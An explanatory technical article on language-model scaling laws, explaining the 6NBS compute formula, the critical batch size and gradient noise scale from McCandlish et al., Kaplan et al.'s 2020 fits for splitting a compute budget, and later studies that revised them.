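# Model size and batch size under a fixed compute budget: Kaplan et al.'s scaling laws and their revisions

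## How training compute divides into model size, batch size and steps

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Developers train it by running it over a large body of text and adjusting it many thousands of times so that the actual next words get higher probabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can use a larger model, more text per adjustment (batch size) or more adjustments (steps), but increasing one leaves less compute for the others.

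Scaling laws are equations, fitted to many training runs, that relate model size, batch size and number of steps to how well the trained model predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used such equations to work out how best to divide a compute budget, and concluded that most of any increase should go to model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded that a larger share should go to training on more text. Researchers are still studying how large the batch should be, meaning how much text to use in each training step.

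### Loss, tokens and steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The OpenAI experiments used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token averaged 4.3 characters, so ten words came to about fourteen tokens. The model trains on sequences of a fixed number of tokens, called the context length, and predicts each token using only the earlier tokens in the sequence.

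If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position is −ln p. The average over many positions is the loss L, measured in nats per token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. Lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, e^L, which is equivalent.

Developers care about loss because it tracks much more than a model's skill at guessing the next token of a web page. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure for comparing progress between AI companies. Jared Kaplan, who has since co-founded Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first stage of training on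 raw text. He adds that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, and he sees drawbacks in basing safety limits on it.

The parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the model size N is the number of parameters. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. It then takes a step, shifting all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. B is the number of tokens in a batch, and S is the number of steps. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so steps have to happen one after another, while the tokens within a batch can be processed on many chips at once.

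### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. These two operations per parameter add up to 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, a guide written at Google DeepMind, shows why. For each matrix, the backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the matrix's parameters, which is used to update them, and with respect to its inputs, which is used to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each derivative takes a matrix product as large as the one in the forward pass,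 so the backward pass adds 4N operations per token, for a total of 6N. The update itself takes only a handful of operations per parameter once per step, compared with about three million per parameter for the two passes over a batch of half a million tokens.

A run of S steps with B tokens each processes B × S tokens, and so

C ≈ 6 × N × B × S.

Kaplan and colleagues state C in PF-days. One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

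The formula is approximate because it leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with context length, which is small when the context is short relative to the model's width. N must also count only the parameters that each token passes through. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many parallel blocks, that is far fewer than the total. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, makes a similar adjustment for T5, an older design in which each token uses only half of the parameters.

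With those provisos, the formula is still used. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it to report compute, in PF-days, for models trained on chemical data. Some duties under the European Union's AI Act also depend on how much compute went into a model, and the European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) give C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens as one way to estimate it, citing Kaplan and colleagues. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%.

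For example, a model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 100,000 steps with a batch of 500,000 tokens, processes 50 billion tokens. This requires 6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^10 = 3 × 10^20 operations, or about 3.5 PF-days. In its worked examples, the European Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At this rate, the run would take a single chip a week. Every row below requires the same 3 × 10^20 operations.

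| Use of the budget | Parameters (N) | Tokens per batch (B) | Steps (S) | Tokens processed (B × S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 500,000 | 100,000 | 50 billion |
| Double the model, halve the steps | 2 billion | 500,000 | 50,000 | 25 billion |
| Double the model, halve the batch | 2 billion | 250,000 | 100,000 | 25 billion |
| Double the batch, halve the steps | 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 50 billion |
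| Double the batch, halve the model | 500 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 billion |

The formula gives the compute each row uses, but not which row ends with the lowest loss. It also leaves out time. With enough chips, the runs of 50,000 steps could finish in about half the time of the others, because only the steps have to run one after another.

### What "a longer batch" can mean

The term "batch size" causes confusion because it can mean the number of sequences or the number of tokens. For example, a batch of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each contains 524,288 tokens.

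Increasing the number of sequences in a batch from 512 to 1,024, with 1,024 tokens in each, doubles B to 1,048,576 tokens. Keeping 512 sequences and lengthening each to 2,048 tokens doubles B as well, but it also gives the later tokens more preceding text to draw on and adds attention compute that 6NBS omits.

The phrase can also loosely mean training for longer. In that case B stays at 524,288 and S rises. Doubling the steps also doubles compute, but the extra steps come at the end of the run, and adding chips cannot make them run in parallel with the earlier ones.

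Some papers count a batch in sequences and others in tokens, so the same run can have a reported batch size of "512" or "half a million". Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, uses separate symbols for the two. Batch size in tokens is the number of sequences times their length, and training tokens are batch size in tokens times steps. He also points out that the best-known scaling laws since 2020 include model size and training tokens but not how those tokens are divided between batch size and steps. Such a law predicts the same loss for the starting point and the doubled-batch run in the table above, because both have 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens.

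Tokens processed are also different from tokens in the dataset. Training can go through the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Compute depends on the tokens processed, whether or not they are new. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model of 2.6 billion parameters whose developer had 61 billion tokens of text and went through them 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens, which is the number used in the formula. Kaplan and colleagues define D as the size of the dataset, while most later work uses it for the tokens processed in training, and the two are equal only when no text repeats.

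### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked on the forum Reddit. Each link had to have earned at least 3 "karma" from other users, a rough sign that somebody found the page worthwhile. The collection held 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of those tokens for measuring the loss. For some runs, they cut the training text to as few as 22 million tokens.

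Kaplan et al. trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position in the sequence into a list of numbers for the network to work on. In small models, these tables hold most of the parameters. A network with one layer of width 8 has 768 parameters by the paper's formula, and its token table adds another 400,000. In the largest model, with 48 layers of width 1,600, the token table adds only about 5%. Kaplan et al. left embeddings out because the relation between size and loss then fell on one line, whereas with embeddings included it also seemed to depend on the number of layers.

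The clean line matters because it means a single number, N, can represent the whole design. With N held fixed, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A wide model with 6 layers had a loss within 3% of the 48-layer model's.

Most runs used a context of 1,024 tokens, batches of 512 sequences (2^19 tokens) and 250,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to zero. Each such run processed about 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes over the available text. For the largest model, the compute formula 6NBS gives nearly 14 PF-days. A model overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of new text. The team saw no sign of this on the full dataset except in the largest models, so they treated the full dataset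 as if it were unlimited.

Kaplan et al. used the same batch size in most runs, so they did not search over model size, batch size and steps together. They varied the batch size in a separate set of runs, on two model sizes, and used a formula to work out how much compute the main runs would have needed at other batch sizes. Their conclusions about model size therefore come more directly from the data than their conclusions about batch size.

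### Loss against model size and against data

Two of the laws Kaplan et al. fitted each relate the loss to a single variable. Both are power laws, so multiplying the variable by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the variable's starting value. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

For models that have trained nearly as far as they can on ample text,

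L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters.

For a large model on a limited dataset, where training stops once the loss on unseen text no longer falls,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens.

D is the size of the dataset. The constants N_c and D_c depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning, so the exponents matter more. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95, a fall of about 5%. Doubling the dataset lowers the loss by a little over 6%.

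By the first law, doubling a model from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters lowers its loss by about 5%, from about 2.38 to 2.25. This raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from 9.3% to 10.5%. To halve the loss by size alone, a developer would need about 9,000 times as many parameters. Returns diminish steeply, but over the range of the experiments they did so at a steady rate, which makes planning possible. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the lines at the large end, but they knew one must come, since the formulas predict a loss that falls towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. They had no theory to explain the exponents, so extrapolation relies on the fits alone.

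The laws for N and D each assume that nothing else is in short supply, so comparing 6% with 5% doesn't show that adding text is a better use of compute than enlarging the model. The law for N assumes that the model trains almost to its limit, however much compute that takes, and the law for D assumes a model large enough to get the most out of the text. With a budget of 3 × 10^20 operations, neither assumption holds. Doubling the billion-parameter model halves the number of tokens it can train on, so the larger model is worthwhile only if it gains more from its size than it loses from the shorter training. Deciding where the next unit of compute should go therefore requires a law in which model size and training vary together, and an account of how far a larger batch can replace more steps.

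## The critical batch size and why larger batches stop helping

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows a longer step, so training needs fewer steps. Doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of steps, but doubling a large one saves almost no steps and still doubles the compute per step. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derived a formula for the batch size at which this change happens and tested it on tasks from reading handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. Kaplan et al. later used the formula to correct their language-model runs for batch size.

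### A batch as a sample of the gradient

Ideally, each training step would use the true gradient, G, which is the average over all the text the model could learn from. Computing G would mean processing the whole dataset before every step, so the training program averages over one batch instead. The batch gradient equals G on average but varies from batch to batch. If the program draws its examples independently, this variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B, just as the variance of a poll's result falls as more people are surveyed.

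Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 1, and the gradients of individual examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. One example gives almost no information about which way to move the parameter. The average of 100 examples has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the true gradient. With 10,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.1, so a second batch of that size would give nearly the same estimate. Doubling the batch to 20,000 would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.07.

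When batches are very small, each update is mostly noise, which averages out only over many updates. Merging two of these batches and taking one step twice as large makes about as much progress as taking two separate steps, and uses the same compute.

### The improvement from one step

Let the program take a step of size ε against the batch gradient. Expanding the loss to second order in ε gives

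expected loss after the step ≈ L − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

|G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of individual examples, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The term −ε|G|² is the reduction in loss from moving downhill. It does not depend on the batch size, because the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average. The ε² terms are the increase in loss from overshooting on a curved surface. GᵀHG comes from movement along the true gradient, and tr(HΣ)/B comes from the random movement that noise adds. Only tr(HΣ)/B shrinks as the batch grows.

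For a very small ε, the ε² terms hardly matter, so a larger batch barely improves the step. Its benefit comes from making a longer step safe. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size,

ε_best = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with ε_max = |G|² / GᵀHG,

and substituting this back gives the expected fall in the loss,

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with ΔL_max = |G|⁴ / (2GᵀHG).

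ΔL_max is what a step along the exact gradient would achieve. The quantity

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

is the noise scale. A batch of one tenth of B_noise achieves 9% of the maximum improvement per step, a batch equal to B_noise achieves 50%, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91%. In the example with one parameter, the curvature cancels and B_noise is 10²/1² = 100 examples.

The learning rate therefore has to rise with the batch size. When McCandlish and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters directly against the batch gradient, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and then leveled off, as predicted. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the best learning rate at first grew as a power of the batch size, with an exponent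 between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task. A developer who enlarges the batch without raising the learning rate will miss much of the benefit. Raising the rate too far can do harm, because under the formula any step longer than twice ε_best increases the expected loss.

### The simple noise scale and how to measure it

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, far too many to compute. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel out of the formula and leave

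B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

In most papers, "gradient noise scale" refers to this simple noise scale. It is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters and divided by |G|², the squared size of the average gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the expected squared error of the batch gradient equals |G|². OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a blog post about the work, describes the noise scale as a measure of how varied the data looks to the model at a given stage. A few examples are enough to estimate the gradient if they all push the parameters the same way, but a large batch still adds information if they push in many different directions.

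Measuring the simple noise scale takes almost no extra computation when many chips share a batch. The squared length of a batch gradient is, on average, |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so noise makes gradients from small batches longer. Each chip computes a gradient on its own part of the batch, and the program averages these gradients, which gives squared lengths for a small batch and a large one. Suppose the average squared length is 11 for batches of 10,000 tokens and 2 for batches of 100,000. The two equations give |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 100,000, so the simple noise scale is 100,000 tokens. Single measurements fluctuate a lot, so McCandlish et al. smoothed the estimates of tr(Σ) and |G|² over many steps before dividing the first by the second.

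### What the derivation assumes

McCandlish et al. acknowledge "many unfounded assumptions" in this argument and list six caveats.

- The formula describes the best single step, and a series of individually best steps can be a poor way to train. When they followed a nearly exact gradient and chose the best step length each time, the first few steps lowered the loss a great deal and later ones achieved little.
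- Real loss surfaces are poorly conditioned, meaning that they curve far more sharply in some directions than in others. Parameters then bounce back and forth across the steep directions, so the actual progress differs from ΔL. The authors expected the relative speeds of different batch sizes to hold up better than the absolute progress.
- Where the curvature is uneven, the simple noise scale can differ from the full one.
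- The learning rate must be close to its best value.
- The expansion stops at second order. They expected this to matter less than the conditioning or the learning rate.
- The argument concerns the loss on training data and leaves open whether large batches produce models that do worse on new data.

The derivation also assumes plain SGD, while language models usually train with Adam. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives this mismatch and the assumption of equal curvature as the two main reasons to doubt the simple noise scale for language models.

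Uneven curvature has a large effect in practice. In an experiment described in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), making the batch 16 times larger partway through training a language model left the loss higher than it would otherwise have been. Keeping small-batch updates in only the most sharply curved 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training. Doing the same for an equal number of random directions barely helped. A single noise scale for the whole model averages over directions that respond very differently to batch size.

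Experiments also show that the noise scale depends on the learning rate. McCandlish et al. temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 in both an image classifier and a language model. The simple noise scale rose about 16-fold and fell back when they restored the settings. When the learning rate is too low, the parameters settle closer to a minimum, where the true gradient is small compared with the noise. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs, reports a similar sensitivity. It also reports that noise scales from well-tuned runs were similar even when the batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. A noise scale from a poorly tuned run is therefore of little use for choosing a batch size.

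### Exchanging steps for tokens

The improvement per step leads to a rule for whole training runs. Suppose a run with enormous batches, and hence almost exact gradients, reaches a given loss in S_min steps. With a batch of B tokens, each step achieves only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) as much, so the same progress takes 1 + B_noise/B steps. If B_noise stays constant, the whole run takes

S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B) steps

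and processes E = B × S = S_min (B + B_noise) tokens. As B shrinks towards zero, E falls towards its minimum, E_min = S_min × B_noise. Hence S/S_min − 1 = B_noise/B and E/E_min − 1 = B/B_noise, and multiplying the two gives

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The noise scale changes during training. For a fixed batch size, the relation still holds if B_noise is replaced by its average over the run, with each part of the run weighted by the number of steps it would take at a very large batch size.

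The critical batch size is

B_crit = E_min / S_min.

In the theory, B_crit equals this averaged noise scale, but researchers measure the two differently. To find B_crit, they train to the same loss at many batch sizes and fit the relation to the steps and tokens each run took. They measure the noise scale from the gradients of a single run and use it to predict B_crit with less compute.

The table shows the trade-off for a model that needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens to reach a chosen loss. Its critical batch size is 1 million tokens.

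| Batch size | Relative to B_crit | Steps | Steps relative to minimum | Tokens | Tokens relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 110,000 | 11 | 11 billion | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 1 | 20,000 | 2 | 20 billion | 2 |
| 10 million | 10 | 11,000 | 1.1 | 110 billion | 11 |

All three runs end at the same loss. Because the model is the same, compute is proportional to tokens. Increasing the batch size from 100,000 to 1 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 82% and raises compute by 82%. Increasing it again to 10 million cuts the remaining steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much compute.

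The benefit of doubling the batch size falls smoothly as the batch grows. Doubling a batch of 0.1 B_crit cuts steps by 45% and uses 9% more compute. For small batches, as OpenAI puts it, a developer can run twice as many chips for half as long. At B_crit, doubling cuts steps by 25% and uses 50% more compute, and at ten times B_crit it cuts them by less than 5% and uses 91% more. B_crit is a compromise between time and compute, so a developer with idle chips and a deadline may reasonably use a larger batch.

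Reported critical batch sizes can differ several-fold just because papers define the term differently. A run at B_crit uses twice the minimum compute, while Aach and colleagues allow only a 20% overhead, measured as the batch size doubles. By the relation above, a run uses 20% more tokens than the minimum at one fifth of B_crit.

The relation also implies that E = E_min + B × S_min, so a smaller batch should never need more tokens to reach a given loss. But in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found cases with a constant learning rate in which smaller batches needed more tokens.

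### The 2018 measurements

McCandlish et al. compared the noise scale with measured critical batch sizes on image classification, image generation, language modeling and games. For each task, they trained at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. They chose several performance targets, such as an error rate or a game score, and recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run at each batch size needed to reach them. They fitted the steps-tokens relation to these points to get B_crit. They measured the simple noise scale from a single well-tuned run per task.

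The relation fitted most tasks well, but some Atari games departed from it at very small batch sizes. The authors thought this might be because they had not tuned settings such as momentum for small batches.

The table gives their figures for whole training runs, with noise scales averaged over each run. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and an autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it.

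| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Noise scale divided by critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (SVHN) | 40 images | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder (SVHN) | 200 images | 10 | 0.05 |
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 images | 900 | 4.5 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | 500 images | 4,000 | 8 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 900 images | 2,000 | 2.2 |
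| Classifying large photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 images | 30,000 | 2 |
| Language modeling (Billion Word) | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven Atari games | 400 to 8,000 frames | 1,000 to 20,000 | above 1 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 3 million frames | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota 2, five against five | over 8 million frames (estimate) | 24 million | not known |

The paper's text gives the range of critical batch sizes as 20 to over 10 million. The top figure is a lower bound for five-against-five Dota rather than a measurement. It is the batch size used by the team training the Dota agent, since full scans would have taken too much compute. The measured values run from 40 images to 3 million frames, a factor of 75,000.

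Over such a wide range, a statistic that takes little compute and is accurate to within a factor of ten is useful, because a developer can use it to decide whether the batch size should be in the hundreds or the millions. It is too rough for choosing between half a million tokens and 2 million. The authors describe the agreement as holding at the order-of-magnitude level, but for the two autoencoders the noise scale was 20 times too small. They could not explain why it was too low on some tasks and too high on others. For the SVHN classifier trained with SGD, they also estimated the full noise scale by testing how far the loss could fall along gradients from batches of different sizes, and this estimate was closer to B_crit than the simple noise scale was.

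B_crit also depends on the training method. Other researchers had trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 64,000 images, about four times the critical size in the table, without losing efficiency. McCandlish et al. suggest that newer techniques, such as setting a separate learning rate for each layer, may explain the difference.

The language-modeling test used an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The team varied both the number of sequences in a batch and their length, and found that the noise scale and the critical batch size depended mainly on the total number of tokens. They therefore measured batch size in tokens, as Kaplan et al. later did.

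On most tasks, the critical batch size grew at least tenfold during training. For the LSTM, it rose from 700 tokens early on to 100,000. As the loss falls, the true gradient shrinks while the differences between individual examples' gradients stay about as large, so the noise scale rises. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that first learns edges and textures, which it can pick up from a handful of images, and only later learns to tell cats from dogs, which takes many more.

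A fixed batch is then relatively large at the start of a run and small at the end. The theory's best schedule keeps the batch proportional to the square root of the noise scale, so that saving one more step takes the same number of extra examples at every stage. For the SVHN classifier, the theory predicted a gain of only about 4% over a fixed batch. The measured gains were also modest, though some were larger than the theory could explain.

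### How well the noise scale works for language models

The 2018 evidence on language came from LSTMs, and tests on Transformers are less favorable to the noise scale. Aach and colleagues found that it followed the general trend of the critical batch size but was usually too low for language models and image generators. For image classification it was too high, as in 2018, although that gap largely closed when they used the 50% definition of B_crit. They suggest that uneven curvature partly explains the mismatch. Language data is known to produce uneven curvature because a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

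Merrill and colleagues found a much larger gap. They continued training checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open language models, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, running each checkpoint at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They counted a batch size as acceptable if its final loss was at most 0.01 above that of smaller batches. The largest acceptable batch size rose quickly early in training and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend.

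Part of that gap comes from the definition, because a batch can pass the OLMo test without being efficient by the 50% standard. Aach et al. consider the test's result closer to the largest batch that does not damage training, and their own runs show a much smaller gap in the same direction. For language models, the noise scale is therefore better read as a rough lower bound than as an estimate. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training the OLMo family, likewise treats it as a useful intuition and not an exact estimator.

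### Kaplan et al.'s fit for language models

These doubts affect Kaplan et al.'s results less than one might expect. They found that the noise scale roughly matched the critical batch size of their Transformers, but they used direct measurements of B_crit in all their later calculations. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of two sizes at a range of batch sizes, fitted the steps-tokens relation at many values of the loss, and obtained

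B_crit ≈ 2.1 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens.

The critical batch size, B_crit, roughly doubles each time the loss, L, falls by 13%. L is the loss at which training stops, so B_crit describes the whole run up to that point.

With B_crit known, the steps-tokens relation converts a run at their standard batch of 2^19 tokens into the minimum steps and minimum compute for the same loss:

S_min = S / (1 + B_crit/B) and C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit).

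The last two columns of the table apply these formulas.

| Target loss (nats per token) | Critical batch size | Steps at the standard batch, relative to minimum | Compute at the standard batch, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 million tokens | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 million tokens | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.7 million tokens | 16 | 1.1 |

For a model that stops at a loss of 4, the standard batch is too large and wastes nearly two thirds of the compute. For a model that reaches a loss of 2, training with the same batch wastes little compute but takes 16 times the minimum number of steps. Comparing the two runs without a correction would make the weaker model look less efficient than it could be. Kaplan et al. explain that they did not train at the critical batch size because it changes with the target loss.

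The formula does not include N. Kaplan et al. concluded that model size affects the critical batch size only through the loss, so a large and a small model have the same B_crit at the same loss, and a large model can use bigger batches later because it reaches lower losses. The theory gives some reason to expect this, since tr(Σ) and |G|² are both sums over all the parameters. Adding parameters therefore tends to increase both without changing their ratio. The LSTMs of 2018 behaved this way across three sizes, and the two Transformers in Kaplan et al.'s scans fell on one curve.

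Two model sizes are weak evidence for a rule that Kaplan et al. applied to all their models. Later work supports their claim that the critical batch size doesn't depend directly on model size. Aach and colleagues found roughly equal noise scales at equal loss in language models from 22 million to 1 billion parameters, when they adjusted the learning rate and initial weights for each model's width. It is less clear that loss is the right variable to use instead of size, because later measurements, including Schaipp's, link the critical batch size to the amount of training data.

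Kaplan et al. were "not especially confident" in their formula for the critical batch size at losses far outside the range they had tested. An error there would change how many steps a large run needs, and so how long it takes. Their numbers already disagree near the edge of that range. They put the critical batch size at 1 to 2 million tokens for their largest models at convergence. The formula gives those sizes at losses between about 3.1 and 2.7. But by their law for model size, a model with 1.5 billion parameters should converge at a loss of about 2.3, where the formula gives 4 million tokens.

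The formula is also provisional. Kaplan et al. expected the critical batch size to grow without limit as the loss approaches the lowest value any model can reach, because the true gradient vanishes there while the noise remains. They knew this value was above zero but not what it was, so they chose a formula in which the critical size grows without limit only as the loss approaches zero. The formula would therefore give batch sizes that are too small near the true minimum.

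## How Kaplan et al. split a fixed compute budget

On a fixed budget, doubling a model's size lowers the loss it could eventually reach but halves the number of tokens it can train on. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues fitted an equation relating loss to model size and training steps, adjusted their runs for batch size, and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute level. They concluded that if compute grows tenfold, the model should grow about fivefold, the batch by about 70% and the number of steps by less than 10%.

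### Loss as a function of model size and steps

The fitted equation is

L(N, S_min) = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (S_c/S_min)^0.76.

N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, and S_min is the number of steps the model would have needed with very large batches. The fit gave N_c ≈ 6.5 × 10^13 parameters and S_c ≈ 2,100 steps. The first exponent was 0.077, nearly the same as the 0.076 from the earlier fit to model size alone.

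The first term is the loss the model would reach after unlimited training on ample text. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Doubling the model's size lowers the first term by 5%, and doubling the number of training steps lowers the second by 41%. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is about 2.35. The second is 0.52 after 5,000 steps, 0.31 after 10,000 and 0.05 after 100,000. Early in training, adding steps therefore lowers the loss much more than adding parameters does, but the benefit of adding steps soon becomes small.

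The second term doesn't contain N, so models of every size approach their final loss along the same curve. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss surface late in training seems to have roughly the same mix of sharply and gently curved directions for small and large models. They fitted the equation to runs with the Adam optimizer, using every step after the learning rate's initial rise. The fit is poor very early in training, which matters because the best split uses few steps.

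To apply the equation to an actual run, S_min has to be replaced by S/(1 + B_crit/B), the conversion for batch size. Su, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, a report from the Chinese technology company Meituan, write out the result:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076 + [S_c (1 + B_crit(L)/B) / S]^0.76.

The loss appears on both sides of the equation because the critical batch size depends on it, so Kaplan et al. solve the equation numerically. For their largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the original constants give a loss of about 2.4 after 250,000 steps with a batch of 2^19 tokens. The critical batch size at that loss is 3.3 million tokens, six times the batch used, so the 250,000 steps make the same progress as 34,000 steps with very large batches. The model's loss is still about 5% above its converged value.

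Su and colleagues also tested the equation on larger models by estimating its constants from ten models with at most 60 million parameters, then predicting the loss curves of models with up to 33 billion. On C4, a cleaned collection of web text, the prediction for a model with 2 billion parameters stayed close to the actual curve. On a mixture of English, Chinese and code, the prediction for the 33-billion-parameter model was accurate after about 200,000 steps but less accurate before that. These results are good evidence for the form of the equation but weaker evidence for the best split, because the tests compared predicted and actual curves for individual models, not different ways of spending the same budget.

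### Correcting the runs for batch size

A single training run gives the loss at every step, and so at every amount of compute up to the run's total. Kaplan and colleagues overlaid the loss curves for models of many sizes and noted which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the uncorrected data, the best model size grew as C^0.88, where C is compute.

This exponent is too high because nearly all the runs used the same batch of 2^19 tokens. Runs with small budgets end at a high loss, where the critical batch size is much smaller than this batch. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the best small models therefore trained for only a few hundred steps. With so few steps, it is better to shrink the model so that it can train for more steps on the same budget. The best model size in these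 runs was therefore too low at small budgets and rose too steeply as the budget grew.

Kaplan et al. therefore replaced each run's compute with the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss, C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit). This correction divides the compute by more than six at a loss of 5, but reduces it by only 16% at a loss of 2.5. On the corrected data, the best model size grew as C_min^0.73.

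The correction also lowered the exponent for how fast the loss falls with compute, from 0.057 in the raw data to 0.050. With 1,000 times more compute, the loss would fall by 33% on the raw trend and 29% on the corrected one. Part of the apparent improvement in the raw data came from large runs wasting less of their compute than small ones. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected trend for extrapolation. They left one-layer networks out of the fit because the switch from one layer to two produces a visible lump in the curve.

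Training at the critical batch size from the start was impractical because that size changes with the target loss. The correction also makes each run more useful, since a run at a fixed batch size passes through many loss values and the formula gives a minimum compute for each.

Porian and colleagues tested the correction more directly. They first copied the fixed batch size and other main settings that Kaplan et al. used in 2020, and obtained exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets, close to the original 0.88. They then chose a suitable batch size for each model, keeping the original compute count and learning-rate warmup. The exponent fell to 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan et al. had calculated. They also retuned the learning rate and one of Adam's settings, so the drop does not come from batch size alone. Still, the agreement suggests that the batch-size formula properly corrected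 for the fixed batch size, although the same study found that 0.73 was too high for other reasons.

### Deriving the best split

The fitted equation also gives the best split directly, without any search through the runs. The minimum number of tokens for a given loss is B_crit × S_min, so the minimum compute is

C_min = 6 × N × B_crit × S_min.

No single run achieves both the minimum compute and the minimum number of steps. A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum of each. This doubles both sides of the equation, so the derivation works the same way.

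Solving for the steps and substituting them into the loss gives

L = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (6 × N × B_crit × S_c / C_min)^0.76.

With C_min fixed, increasing the model size N by 1% lowers the first term by 0.076%. It also reduces the number of steps by about 1%, which raises the second term by 0.76%. B_crit depends on the loss, but this doesn't affect the result, because at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged.

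The loss is lowest where the gain and the cost are equal:

0.076 × (N_c/N)^0.076 = 0.76 × (S_c/S_min)^0.76.

The second term must therefore be one tenth of the first. The first term is the converged loss, so training should stop when the loss is about 10% above that, whatever the budget. With the exponents that Su and colleagues measured on C4, the figure is 11%.

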